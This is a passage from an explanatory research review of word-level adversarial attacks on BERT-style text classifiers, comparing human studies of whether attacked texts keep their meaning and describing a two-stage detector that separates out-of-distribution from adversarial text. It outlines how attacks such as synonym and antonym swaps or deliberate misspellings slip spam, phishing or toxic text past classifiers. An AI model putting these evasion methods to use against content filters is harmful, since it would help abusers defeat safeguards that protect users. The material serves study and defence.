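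The developers asked judges whether each pair of sentences was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, while Morris and colleagues asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. A judge could reasonably call "a riveting ride" and "a baffling ride" similar but deny that the change preserved the meaning.

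The grammar questions also differed. The developers asked raters to score each text on its own, so raters were not asked whether the attack had introduced an error.

Other differences may also have helped TextFooler. The developers' MR texts came from an attack on a recurrent network, which needed slightly fewer changes than the attack on BERT. The developers used two university-educated judges per task, whereas Morris and colleagues used ten crowd workers per text. Neither group asked the same judges both questions about the same texts, so the effect of the wording alone remains unknown.

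The 92% figure concerns whether the correct label stays the same, which can happen even when an altered text loses part of its meaning. The label is more relevant than the meaning for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake.

### A stricter version of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then built TF-adjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but has stricter constraints. They used human ratings to choose the new thresholds:

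1. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, Morris and colleagues chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors, up from 0.5.
2. With that threshold in place, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, using a BERT-based encoder. Workers rated 100 texts from each. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the texts preserved the meaning.
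3. They added LanguageTool, which rejects any swap that appears to introduce a grammatical error.

The table compares the two attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

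Workers were also less able to tell TF-adjusted's texts from the originals. Their accuracy was 58.8%, more than ten points lower than for TextFooler but still above chance.

The paper shows the results of both attacks on ten randomly chosen MR reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TF-adjusted on one. In the review where both succeeded, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TF-adjusted changed it to "some clever traits". Several of TextFooler's other successes reversed the reviewer's opinion. For example, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and a story "powerful enough" to hold the audience became "pompous enough".

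Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to these attacks once the altered texts have to preserve meaning and grammar. But the stricter constraints may also reject good substitutes, so the fall in success rates doesn't mean that most of TextFooler's successes were false. TF-adjusted averaged only 27 queries per MR review. Ranking the roughly 20 words in a review would use most of those queries, so the attack probably often had almost no substitutes to test.

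Removing the word-similarity threshold had the largest effect, raising TF-adjusted's success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, which is higher than TextFooler's. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold instead raised it to 45.0%, and removing the grammar check, only to 15.0%.

### How many of the synonyms are real

PWWS takes all its synonyms from WordNet, but Chiang and Lee found that most of them were for a different sense of the word than the one in the original text. They checked 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. A program guessed the sense in which the original text used each replaced word, and they then looked up the replacement in WordNet. Of 26,600 swaps, 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense and 20.2% used one for the right sense. Another 3.8% used a different form of the same word, such as a noun for a verb.

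By this count, only about one swap in five was a true synonym substitution. The count depends on how well the program guessed the senses and on how WordNet divides words into senses, since a word listed under a different sense may still fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee also didn't ask readers to label the altered news items, so their result is better evidence that the texts lost meaning than that their correct labels changed. Readers can usually still recognise a sports report that has several badly chosen words.

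Even fewer of the candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses, were synonyms. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms for another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. Some may still be acceptable substitutes, because WordNet doesn't list every one, but the attack's filters have to remove many candidates.

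Raising the word-similarity threshold, as TF-adjusted does, removes many unrelated words but favours other forms of the original word over its synonyms, because a word tends to be closer to its other forms in these embeddings. When Chiang and Lee used word similarity to separate right-sense synonyms from other forms of the same word, the score was 0.433, where guessing would score 0.5. In the review about the Philip Glass soundtrack, for example, TF-adjusted changed "film" to "films".

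LanguageTool should reject such swaps when they break the grammar, but it often misses them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues report a grammatical error rate of zero for TF-adjusted, but that rate counts only errors LanguageTool can detect.

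*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the constraints that are meant to preserve meaning. According to Chiang and Lee, it replaced words with their antonyms while keeping the sentence encodings as similar as possible. An ordinary attack can exploit the same weakness even if it isn't designed to. If a constraint wrongly accepts one bad substitute in a hundred, an attack that tests several hundred has a good chance of finding one, and that substitute may well be the one that changes the label.

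### Reviews altered by people

People might find better substitutes than automatic attacks do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, recruited 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB. The workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any. After each attempt they saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, and coloured highlighting showed which words most influenced the prediction.

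The workers changed the label of 86% of the reviews in a practice task where they could use any words. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews. They had 120 people rate the sentiment of the texts and another 120 rate how natural they sounded. If S is an attack's success rate and V is the share of its successes that keep the original sentiment, the rate of real classifier errors is

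valid success rate = S × V

The second-to-last column applies this formula to their figures. The results are approximate because their figures exclude texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Valid success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
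| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| BAE, replacement only | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| particle swarm with HowNet | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer queries than the algorithms but preserved the sentiment less often than any of them. Their failed attempts preserved it much more often, 90% of the time. The genetic attack and BAE also preserved the sentiment more often when they failed, in 98% and 97% of those attempts. One would expect this from a fairly accurate classifier, since actually changing a review's sentiment is an easy way to change its label.

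TextFooler's 93% looks surprisingly high given its low ratings for meaning. This may be because an attack can reverse the meaning of one sentence in a long text without changing the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" ever. TextFooler changed this to "neatest" and the particle swarm attack changed it to "deepest", both of which turn the criticism into something like praise. The judges, who had read the full review, still gave both versions the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it made the reviewer's opinion clear.

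Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, the human ones were not clearly more or less natural than those from the algorithms. TextFooler lowered the naturalness rating by 0.67 points out of 5, and people lowered it by 0.50. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 35% of the human texts, 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's. BAE sometimes inserts fragments of words, as in the example above, where it replaced "dullest" with "liest".

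### Nine attacks judged by 378 readers

The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They used nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Each of the 378 participants saw nine altered texts, one from each attack.

The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, participants read five altered and five original texts without knowing which were which. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. In the second, they learned how many words the attack had changed in four more texts and tried to identify those words. In the third, they compared these four texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered versions kept the meaning.

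The table gives results for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
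| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Across all nine attacks, readers chose the wrong label for 28.1% of the altered texts. This figure overstates the attacks' effect, because readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals. They mislabelled TextFooler's texts only about three percentage points more often than the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. For BAE's and CLARE's texts, their accuracy was little better than chance.

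CLARE's result shows that an altered text can be fluent without keeping its meaning. Raters preferred CLARE's fluency to TextFooler's by a wide margin, but CLARE has no antonym filter.

BAE and the particle swarm attack both did much better in the study by Mozes and colleagues, where 82% of their texts that fooled the classifier kept the sentiment. The difference in length probably explains part of this, since a full IMDB review contains far more clues to the writer's opinion than a text of 50 words or fewer. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per text and left out the neutral ones, which removes some ambiguous cases.

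Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, including 86.8% of those with the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those with the highest. In the texts they suspected, they identified 45.3% of the changed words, or 52.4% when they knew how many words to look for. Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave it the original label.

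The paper's conclusion that grammatical errors don't make a text more suspicious may come from a mistake in the analysis. Participants answered yes or no to whether a text followed the rules of grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised to find that participants reported errors more often in texts they thought a person had written. CLARE's texts also had the most errors when shown alone but the fewest added errors when shown beside the originals, while BERT-Attack's results were the other way round.

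The researchers may have mistakenly counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, which would explain these oddities. In that case, people suspected a larger share of the texts they found ungrammatical (73.0%) than of those they found grammatical (44.6%), as one would expect.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical when people check the text. But they may have overestimated how suspicious a typical adversarial text looks. They sampled texts evenly across levels of alteration, so heavily altered texts may have been more common than in an ordinary attack. They also told participants beforehand that a program had altered some texts by replacing words. Because they tested only sentiment classification, their results may not apply to news topic classification, where an antonym rarely changes the label.

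### Writing new texts instead

An attacker who wants natural text could also write something new. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, find the words that most influence a classifier and have GPT-2 write new texts around them. These texts have no original whose meaning they must keep, so human judges decide the correct label. On hate speech, the comparison with two older attacks came out as follows:

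| Method | Judged natural | Fooled the original classifier | Fooled a second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| HotFlip, word version | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| new texts, words chosen with LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| new texts, words chosen by gradient | 73% | 21% | 36% |

The new texts were more natural than TextFooler's but fooled the original classifier less than half as often. More natural texts aren't always less effective, since the version that used LIME fooled both classifiers as often as HotFlip did and its texts were far more natural.

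### Automatic judges in 2025 and 2026

Because human studies are slow and expensive, researchers often use automatic scores instead. *Q-FAKER* measures the quality of its texts by sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and the number of added grammatical errors. *Logical Hacking* (2025) presents a word-level attack called SCALA. The paper reports that SCALA makes fewer changes and fewer grammatical errors than the attacks it was compared with, while keeping semantic similarity high. It also reports that fine-tuned large language models are still vulnerable to changes in individual words.

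These scores have the same weaknesses as the constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who compared the texts with their originals said the attack had added errors to 40.6%. If an attack also uses these measures to choose its substitutes, it scores well partly because it picked substitutes that satisfy them.

A large language model is a more promising judge than a similarity score because it can assess whether two texts make the same claim. But its judgments also need checking. In the rewriting attacks of 2025 and 2026, Llama-3 too readily accepted rewrites as keeping the original meaning, and GPT-4o evaluated rewrites it had generated itself.

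Researchers could test such a judge on texts that people have already rated. For short reviews, they could use the altered texts and participants' answers that Dyrmishi and colleagues have published. A useful judge would have to agree with readers about CLARE's texts as well as TextFooler's, since a reversed meaning is easiest to miss in fluent texts like CLARE's.

### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

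Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if readers notice the changes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires attacks to be hard for people to notice. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that readers and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so texts that contain them are unlikely to work against a real system. It accepts such texts only for training a classifier to be more robust.

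Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing emails have to get past a filter and then convince a person. If the changes make a phishing email so awkward that the recipient distrusts it, the attack fails even if the email gets past the filter. Their example is a fake news story in which an attack introduced names such as "Donald Hobo".

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that research on adversarial text mixes up several purposes, including security, evaluation and data augmentation. For security research, they recommend testing attacks on security tasks and starting from what real attackers want. They collected a set of such tasks, called Advbench, and built a simple attack from hand-written rules to imitate real attackers. They report that their attack has more practical value than earlier methods.

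*Q-FAKER* is one of the later attacks to use Advbench, whose tasks include detecting disinformation, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. *Q-FAKER*'s quality measures still include fluency and grammar, although spam doesn't always need to be fluent or grammatical.

*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) similarly argues that spammers and social media users are unlikely to use synonym attacks, because they would need to know how the classifier works or have unlimited access to its predictions. But they can easily write "attacs rae", and their readers only have to work out what they mean. In the paper's tests, some of these simple changes reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to that of random guessing.

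The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Someone posting abuse may not care if the target notices odd spelling, as long as the insult is clear, but someone impersonating a bank has to avoid suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the situation, and that human judgement matters less for systems that neither involve nor affect people.

If visible changes are allowed, altered texts no longer have to avoid looking suspicious and often don't have to be grammatical, but they still have to convey the attacker's message. An insult that readers take for a compliment has failed, even if it gets past the filter. Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore a better defense of crude misspellings than of fluent attacks such as CLARE, whose texts looked less suspicious than TextFooler's but lost their original label far more often.

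## How adversarial texts differ from natural out-of-distribution text

Adversarial text could be one kind of out-of-distribution text, since a classifier is trained on neither. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee test this idea by comparing both with ordinary text. They compare the words, the vectors that each layer of the classifier computes, and the final probabilities.

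The distinction affects what a system should do with a suspicious text. If someone has altered a news item, the system can try to undo the changes and classify the result, and its operator learns that an attack is under way. If a news classifier receives a restaurant review, none of its topics is correct, and Chiang and Lee recommend that it make no prediction. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also handles the two kinds of text separately, but treats both as repairable. One of its prompts is for finding the exact tokens that carry malicious noise. Another is for checking whether the style or context of the whole sentence is unusual, and a further prompt is for rewriting the text in more standard language.

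### The texts in the comparison

Chiang and Lee used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on IMDB, SST-2 or AG News. For each classifier, they used the other two datasets and Yelp Polarity as OOD text. The adversarial texts came from Yoo and colleagues' collection, which was made with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted, a stricter variant of TextFooler. This gave 12 combinations of OOD dataset and attack per classifier. Most comparisons used 500 adversarial texts, 500 OOD texts and 500 unaltered ("clean") texts from the classifier's own dataset.

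The researchers split the successful attacks into two halves and took the altered versions from one half and the originals from the other, so that no comparison contained both versions of the same text. If this produced too few originals, they added some that the attack had failed to turn into adversarial examples. They also deleted leftover HTML line-break tags, which would have revealed the source of some texts.

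TF-adjusted succeeds so rarely that some of its groups are small. On SST-2, it supplied 40 texts for BERT and 30 for RoBERTa. On AG News, it supplied 172 for BERT and 183 for RoBERTa.

### Vocabulary

The first comparison uses TF-IDF, a standard way of turning a text into a list of word weights. Each token's weight is its count in the text multiplied by its inverse document frequency, which is commonly

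IDF(t) = log(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain t)

Words that appear in fewer film reviews get higher weights, so "the", which appears in nearly every review, has a weight close to zero. Chiang and Lee calculated the frequencies from 4,000 training texts per class. They scaled each text's list of weights to length 1 and measured its cosine similarity to the average list for the training texts.

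In most combinations, OOD texts were much less similar to the training texts than clean texts were, while adversarial and clean texts had similar scores. The similar scores are unsurprising, because the attacks changed less than a quarter of the words.

Other combinations did not follow this pattern. IMDB film reviews could be closer to the AG News training texts than the AG News test items were. For a classifier trained on SST-2, the scores of clean reviews, AG News items and BAE's adversarial reviews overlapped so much that the three groups were indistinguishable. A detector therefore can't rely on a low score to identify out-of-distribution text, and it can't use the score to find adversarial text in any of these cases.

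Length may explain why film reviews can score as more similar to news than news items do. Suppose the average training list gives equal weight to M tokens, and a text contains k of them, also with equal weight. Their cosine similarity is then √(k/M), so a text with four times as many of these tokens gets twice the score. A long text can therefore score high without being about the same subject. The median IMDB review has 161 words, and the median news item has 44. However, real weights are unequal, and Chiang and Lee don't test this explanation.

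Vocabulary alone is enough to recognise many OOD texts. The word-count detector in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every pairing of IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. It learned a weight for each word from examples of both sources, whereas the TF-IDF comparison reduces a text to one number and uses no OOD examples. The same type of detector reached only 0.775 on IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the correct label, so small edits are hard to detect from word counts even with examples to learn from.

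### Measuring distance inside the classifier

For the hidden layers, the researchers adapted a score from image classification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) had used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* to detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial images, but not to tell them apart.

The score describes each class of training texts as a cloud of points. Let h be the vector of 768 numbers that a layer computes for a text. The centre of class c is its mean, μ_c. A covariance matrix, Σ, describes how far the points spread around their class means in each direction, and all classes share it:

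μ_c = average of h over the training texts in class c

Σ = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training texts, using each text's own class mean

If each cloud follows a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, the score of a new text x is its log density in the best-fitting class. Without a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions, this is

S(x) = max over c of −½ [log |Σ| + D_c²]

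D_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

D_c is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. It counts a step as large if it goes in a direction in which training texts vary little. Since all classes share Σ, the term log |Σ| is the same for every class and every text at a given layer, so

S(x) = constant − ½ × (smallest D_c²)

Sorting texts by this score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the nearest class mean. If each class had its own covariance, log |Σ| would vary by class and the two orders could differ.

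Here is an invented example with two dimensions instead of 768. The mean is (−2, 0) for negative reviews and (2, 0) for positive ones. The variance is 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, with no correlation between the two directions, so

D² = (horizontal difference)² + 4 × (vertical difference)²

| Text | Vector | D² to negative | D² to positive | Score S | Probability of nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
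| clean positive review | (1.8, 0.3) | 14.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 99.9% |
| altered positive review | (−0.3, 0.2) | 3.05 | 5.45 | −0.83 | 76.9% |
| OOD review | (2.1, 1.8) | 29.77 | 12.97 | −5.79 | 99.98% |

The altered review has crossed to the negative side but is still between the two means. In ordinary distance, the altered review and the OOD review are almost equally far from their nearest means, at 1.71 and 1.80. The OOD review has a much lower score because it is far from the means in the vertical direction, where training texts vary little.

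The last column assumes equally common classes, which makes the probability of class c proportional to exp(−½ D_c²). Expanding the square gives

D_c² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The remaining terms are linear in h and have the same form as the input to a softmax output layer. Lee and colleagues use this connection to justify the score. Because the part of the distance that all classes share doesn't affect the probabilities, a text can be far from all the training texts and still get a confident label.

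In the example, the horizontal direction could represent sentiment and the vertical direction subject matter. A restaurant review may praise the food in the same words a film review uses to praise the acting, which places it well on the positive side but far from any film review. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports the same effect in simulated data. When only features unrelated to the label shifted, the classifier's confidence could not be used to detect the shift, however large it was.

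Σ is harder to estimate for a real classifier, because with 768 dimensions it has 295,296 distinct entries. Yoo and colleagues estimated a separate covariance for each class at the last layer and found directions in which the variance was around 10⁻¹². Along such a direction, a difference of 0.00001 adds 100 to D², so numerical errors or a few unusual training texts can greatly change the distance.

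### Early layers and late layers

OOD texts already had lower scores than clean texts in the first layer in every combination that Chiang and Lee tested. Layer 2 separated them best, with a worst AUROC of about 0.85. Results in the later layers depended on the dataset. For the BERT classifier trained on IMDB, AG News items remained easy to recognise throughout, but reviews from SST-2 and Yelp became more like the clean reviews. One sentence in the paper's appendix describes OOD text as harder to recognise in early layers, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts the main text and the detection results.

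Adversarial texts showed the opposite pattern. Their scores were nearly the same as those of clean texts in the early layers, began to differ around layer 10 of 12, and usually differed most in the last layer, where the AUROC was mostly at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS, and at least 0.7 for BAE. The pattern appeared with both the start-marker vector and the average over all tokens, but was clearer with the start-marker vector.

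Adversarial texts probably look normal in the early layers because so few of their words have changed. If an attack changes 6% of a 161-word review, it replaces about ten words. Before the layers mix information between words, those replacements can shift the average vector by only about 6% of the typical difference between an old word's vector and its replacement's. Clean reviews differ from one another far more than that because they discuss different films in different styles. A restaurant review, by contrast, has a different subject throughout.

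An adversarial example changes the classifier's label by definition. The output layer computes the label from the last layer's vector, so by that layer the vector must have crossed a boundary from the original text's class into another. The experiments also show that the change makes adversarial texts look unusual compared with both classes, and that this happens mostly in the last three layers.

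The attack may still have an effect before layer 10. The score compares a text with the training texts, so an altered review could differ considerably from its original at layer 4 and still fall within the normal range. Finding where the change begins would require comparing each altered text with its own original, layer by layer, but Chiang and Lee kept such pairs out of their samples.

In image classifiers, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that early layers often gave better scores than the final one, including for adversarial images made with the DeepFool attack. An image attack can add a little noise to every pixel, which may leave a trace in the early layers that replacing a few words does not.

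Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, offer a possible explanation for the early signal in OOD text. They applied the same kind of distance to RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, using the layer just before the output. With IMDB as the in-distribution dataset and SST-2 as the OOD dataset, the AUROC was 0.996 before fine-tuning and 0.893 after ordinary fine-tuning. They found that the pre-trained model groups texts by domain, and that fine-tuning divides the in-distribution group into classes. OOD texts end up between the classes they most resemble. If fine-tuning changes the early layers less than the late ones, layer 2 would keep more of the grouping by domain. This would fit the results for SST-2 and Yelp reviews, which became more like IMDB reviews in later layers.

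The same experiments suggest a limit to the early signal. When Uppaal and colleagues drew both in-distribution and OOD texts from one news source and separated them by topic, the pre-trained model's AUROC was only 0.550, close to guessing. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. The pre-trained model could recognise a different source but not a new topic from the same source. If layer 2 of a classifier behaves similarly, it would miss many texts that are unusual only in their class. Chiang and Lee's comparison included no such texts, because all their OOD texts came from other datasets.

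Layer 2 may also not be the best choice in general. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, with 2 to 150 classes. The last layer was rarely the best, which agrees with the earlier study, but the best layer varied with the pair and the score. The best method of combining scores from all the layers had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) also combines all the layers, on the grounds that each contains useful information.

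*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that recent studies suggest adversarial texts tend to deviate from the manifold of normal text, the region of the space where normal texts lie. This agrees with the results for the last layers but not the early layers. Whether an adversarial text counts as out-of-distribution may therefore depend on which representation is used.

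### Confidence

Chiang and Lee found that the classifiers gave most clean texts a maximum probability close to 1. For adversarial texts from all four attacks, the maximum probabilities were spread over the whole possible range, from 1/C to 1, where C is the number of classes.

They argue that this result is not trivial, because an attack only has to produce a wrong label, and a classifier can be confident in a wrong label. That is true of attacks by definition, but these four attacks stop once the label changes. An attack that lowers the correct class's probability step by step will often stop just past the decision boundary, where neither class has a large lead. The low confidence is therefore probably due in part to the stopping rule, which an attacker could change. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) warns that detectors based on output-layer signals often overfit to particular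 attacks.

Adversarial texts seem to lower a classifier's confidence mainly because the attack selects edits that do so, and less because the text has been edited at all. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, random spelling errors in one word barely affected confidence. A detector based on maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.577 for these texts, against 0.75 to 0.98 for adversarial texts with BERT. The comparison is rough because the spelling test used a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

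Confidence on OOD text varied. A BERT classifier trained on AG News was quite confident about SST-2 film reviews, although none of its four topics applied to them. For other combinations of classifier and OOD data, confidence was much lower.

The RoBERTa experiments in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* show similar variation. Among pairs of review datasets, the AUROC of maximum probability ranged from 0.575 for an SST-2 classifier given Yelp reviews to 0.859 for a Yelp classifier given SST-2 reviews. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, so high confidence on them was justified. The Yelp classifier's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the SST-2 reviews, and maximum probability was better at identifying them as OOD. When the OOD texts belonged to classes missing from the training data, the AUROC was 0.789 for news and 0.888 for encyclopedia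 entries.

### A detector in two stages

The differences between the layers suggest a way to sort texts into three groups. Chiang and Lee proposed this procedure:

1. Compute the distance score at layer 2. If it is below a threshold, label the text OOD.
2. For the remaining texts, check the classifier's maximum probability. If it is below a second threshold, label the text adversarial. Otherwise, label it clean.

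The order of the checks matters because the classifier's confidence on OOD texts can be high or low, so checking confidence first would mislabel many of them as adversarial. Checking layer 2 first removes most OOD texts but keeps adversarial ones, which still resemble clean texts at that layer.

The second stage uses maximum probability instead of the distance score at layer 12 because maximum probability generally worked better and needs no class means or covariance matrix.

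The next table gives the first stage's AUROC for separating OOD texts from clean and adversarial texts combined, averaged over the four attacks.

| Classifier trained on | OOD texts from | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | AG News | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Yelp | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | AG News | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Yelp | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AG News | IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 |
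| | SST-2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Yelp | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The second stage separates adversarial texts from clean ones. Here, the first figure in each cell is for BERT and the second for RoBERTa.

| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.93 |
| PWWS | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| BAE | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.89, 0.92 |
| TF-adjusted | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.84 |

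Chiang and Lee describe maximum probability as simpler than the detector of Yoo and colleagues but equally powerful. On IMDB reviews altered by the TF-adjusted attack, Yoo and colleagues' detector, which uses the last layer, scored 0.987, while maximum probability scored 0.82 with BERT. The two studies sampled their texts differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that the two methods are equally powerful against this attack.

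### Why the combined accuracy is lower

A working detector also needs thresholds. Chiang and Lee set them without using any OOD or adversarial texts. At each stage, the threshold was the 5th percentile of the scores in a separate set of in-distribution texts, so that about 5% of such texts would fall below it. They then ran both stages together and counted how many texts ended up in the right group. These are the accuracies for BERT, with the range across the three OOD datasets:

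| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83–91% | 76–81% | 75–82% |
| PWWS | 81–91% | 71–76% | 66–74% |
| BAE | 78–89% | 62–67% | 53–63% |
| TF-adjusted | 63–72% | 85–92% | 55–70% |

Random guessing would give 33% with three equal groups, so every result is well above chance. But many are lower than one might expect from the AUROCs.

The main reason is that AUROC measures how well a score ranks texts across all possible thresholds, whereas accuracy depends on one threshold at each stage. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal texts follow bell curves of the same width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal texts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 80% of abnormal texts, compared with about 36% for an AUROC of 0.82 and about 24% for 0.75.

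The published accuracies give a rough estimate of how many Yelp reviews the detector missed. For the IMDB classifier and BAE, accuracy was 89.0% with either SST-2 or AG News as the OOD dataset, and 78.4% with Yelp. The first stage's AUROC was 1.00 for SST-2 and AG News and 0.96 for Yelp, so it probably caught nearly all the SST-2 and AG News texts. The clean and adversarial texts appear to be the same in each case, so the drop of 10.6 points must come from the Yelp reviews. Over 1,500 texts, this is 159 extra errors, so the detector missed about a third of the 500 Yelp reviews. The same calculation for the other three attacks implies that it missed between 25% and 30% of them.

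A similar estimate is possible for the second stage. If each threshold wrongly flags 5% of the clean texts, about 90% pass both. With TF-adjusted on IMDB, the detector sorted 1,083 of 1,500 texts correctly (72.2%). Subtracting 500 OOD texts and about 450 clean ones leaves about 133 correctly sorted adversarial texts out of 500, or 27%. For TextFooler, the same subtraction gives about 84%.

AUROC doesn't predict which OOD dataset will be easiest for the combined detector. For the AG News classifier, SST-2 had the lowest first-stage AUROC but the highest combined accuracy with all four attacks. Many SST-2 scores may be far below the threshold while many others look normal, which would give a mediocre ranking overall but good detection at that threshold.

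Errors also carry over from the first stage to the second. If the first stage misses an OOD text, the second will mislabel it, because it can only label texts clean or adversarial. The second stage's AUROCs don't account for this because Chiang and Lee calculated them as if the first stage had caught every OOD text. They considered this assumption reasonable given the first stage's high AUROCs, but the estimates for Yelp suggest otherwise.

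The thresholds limit accuracy. Even if the first stage caught every OOD text and the second caught every adversarial text that reached it, the first would still wrongly remove about 5% of the adversarial texts, and only about 90% of the clean texts would pass both. If the three groups were the same size, overall accuracy would be about 95%. Someone with examples of the expected attacks and OOD texts could choose better thresholds.

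The highest accuracy, 91.8%, is misleading because it comes from TF-adjusted on SST-2, which had only 40 adversarial texts, compared with 500 clean and 500 OOD texts. Labeling every text clean, or every text OOD, would score 48%, and misclassifying every adversarial text would lower accuracy by less than four percentage points. The highest accuracy with full-sized groups is 91.4%, for TextFooler on IMDB.

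In practice, adversarial texts may also be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are adversarial and the rest are clean. With the same thresholds, the second stage would label about 47 clean texts as adversarial, so most of its warnings would be false even if it caught all 10 attacks.

### How the choice of texts affects the results

Chiang and Lee define OOD by dataset, so their first stage detects a text's source rather than whether the classifier can label it correctly. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB labelled 95.4% of Yelp reviews correctly. Rejecting every Yelp review would therefore lose about 21 correct answers for every error avoided. Rejection makes more sense when an AG News classifier is given film reviews, because none of its labels is correct.

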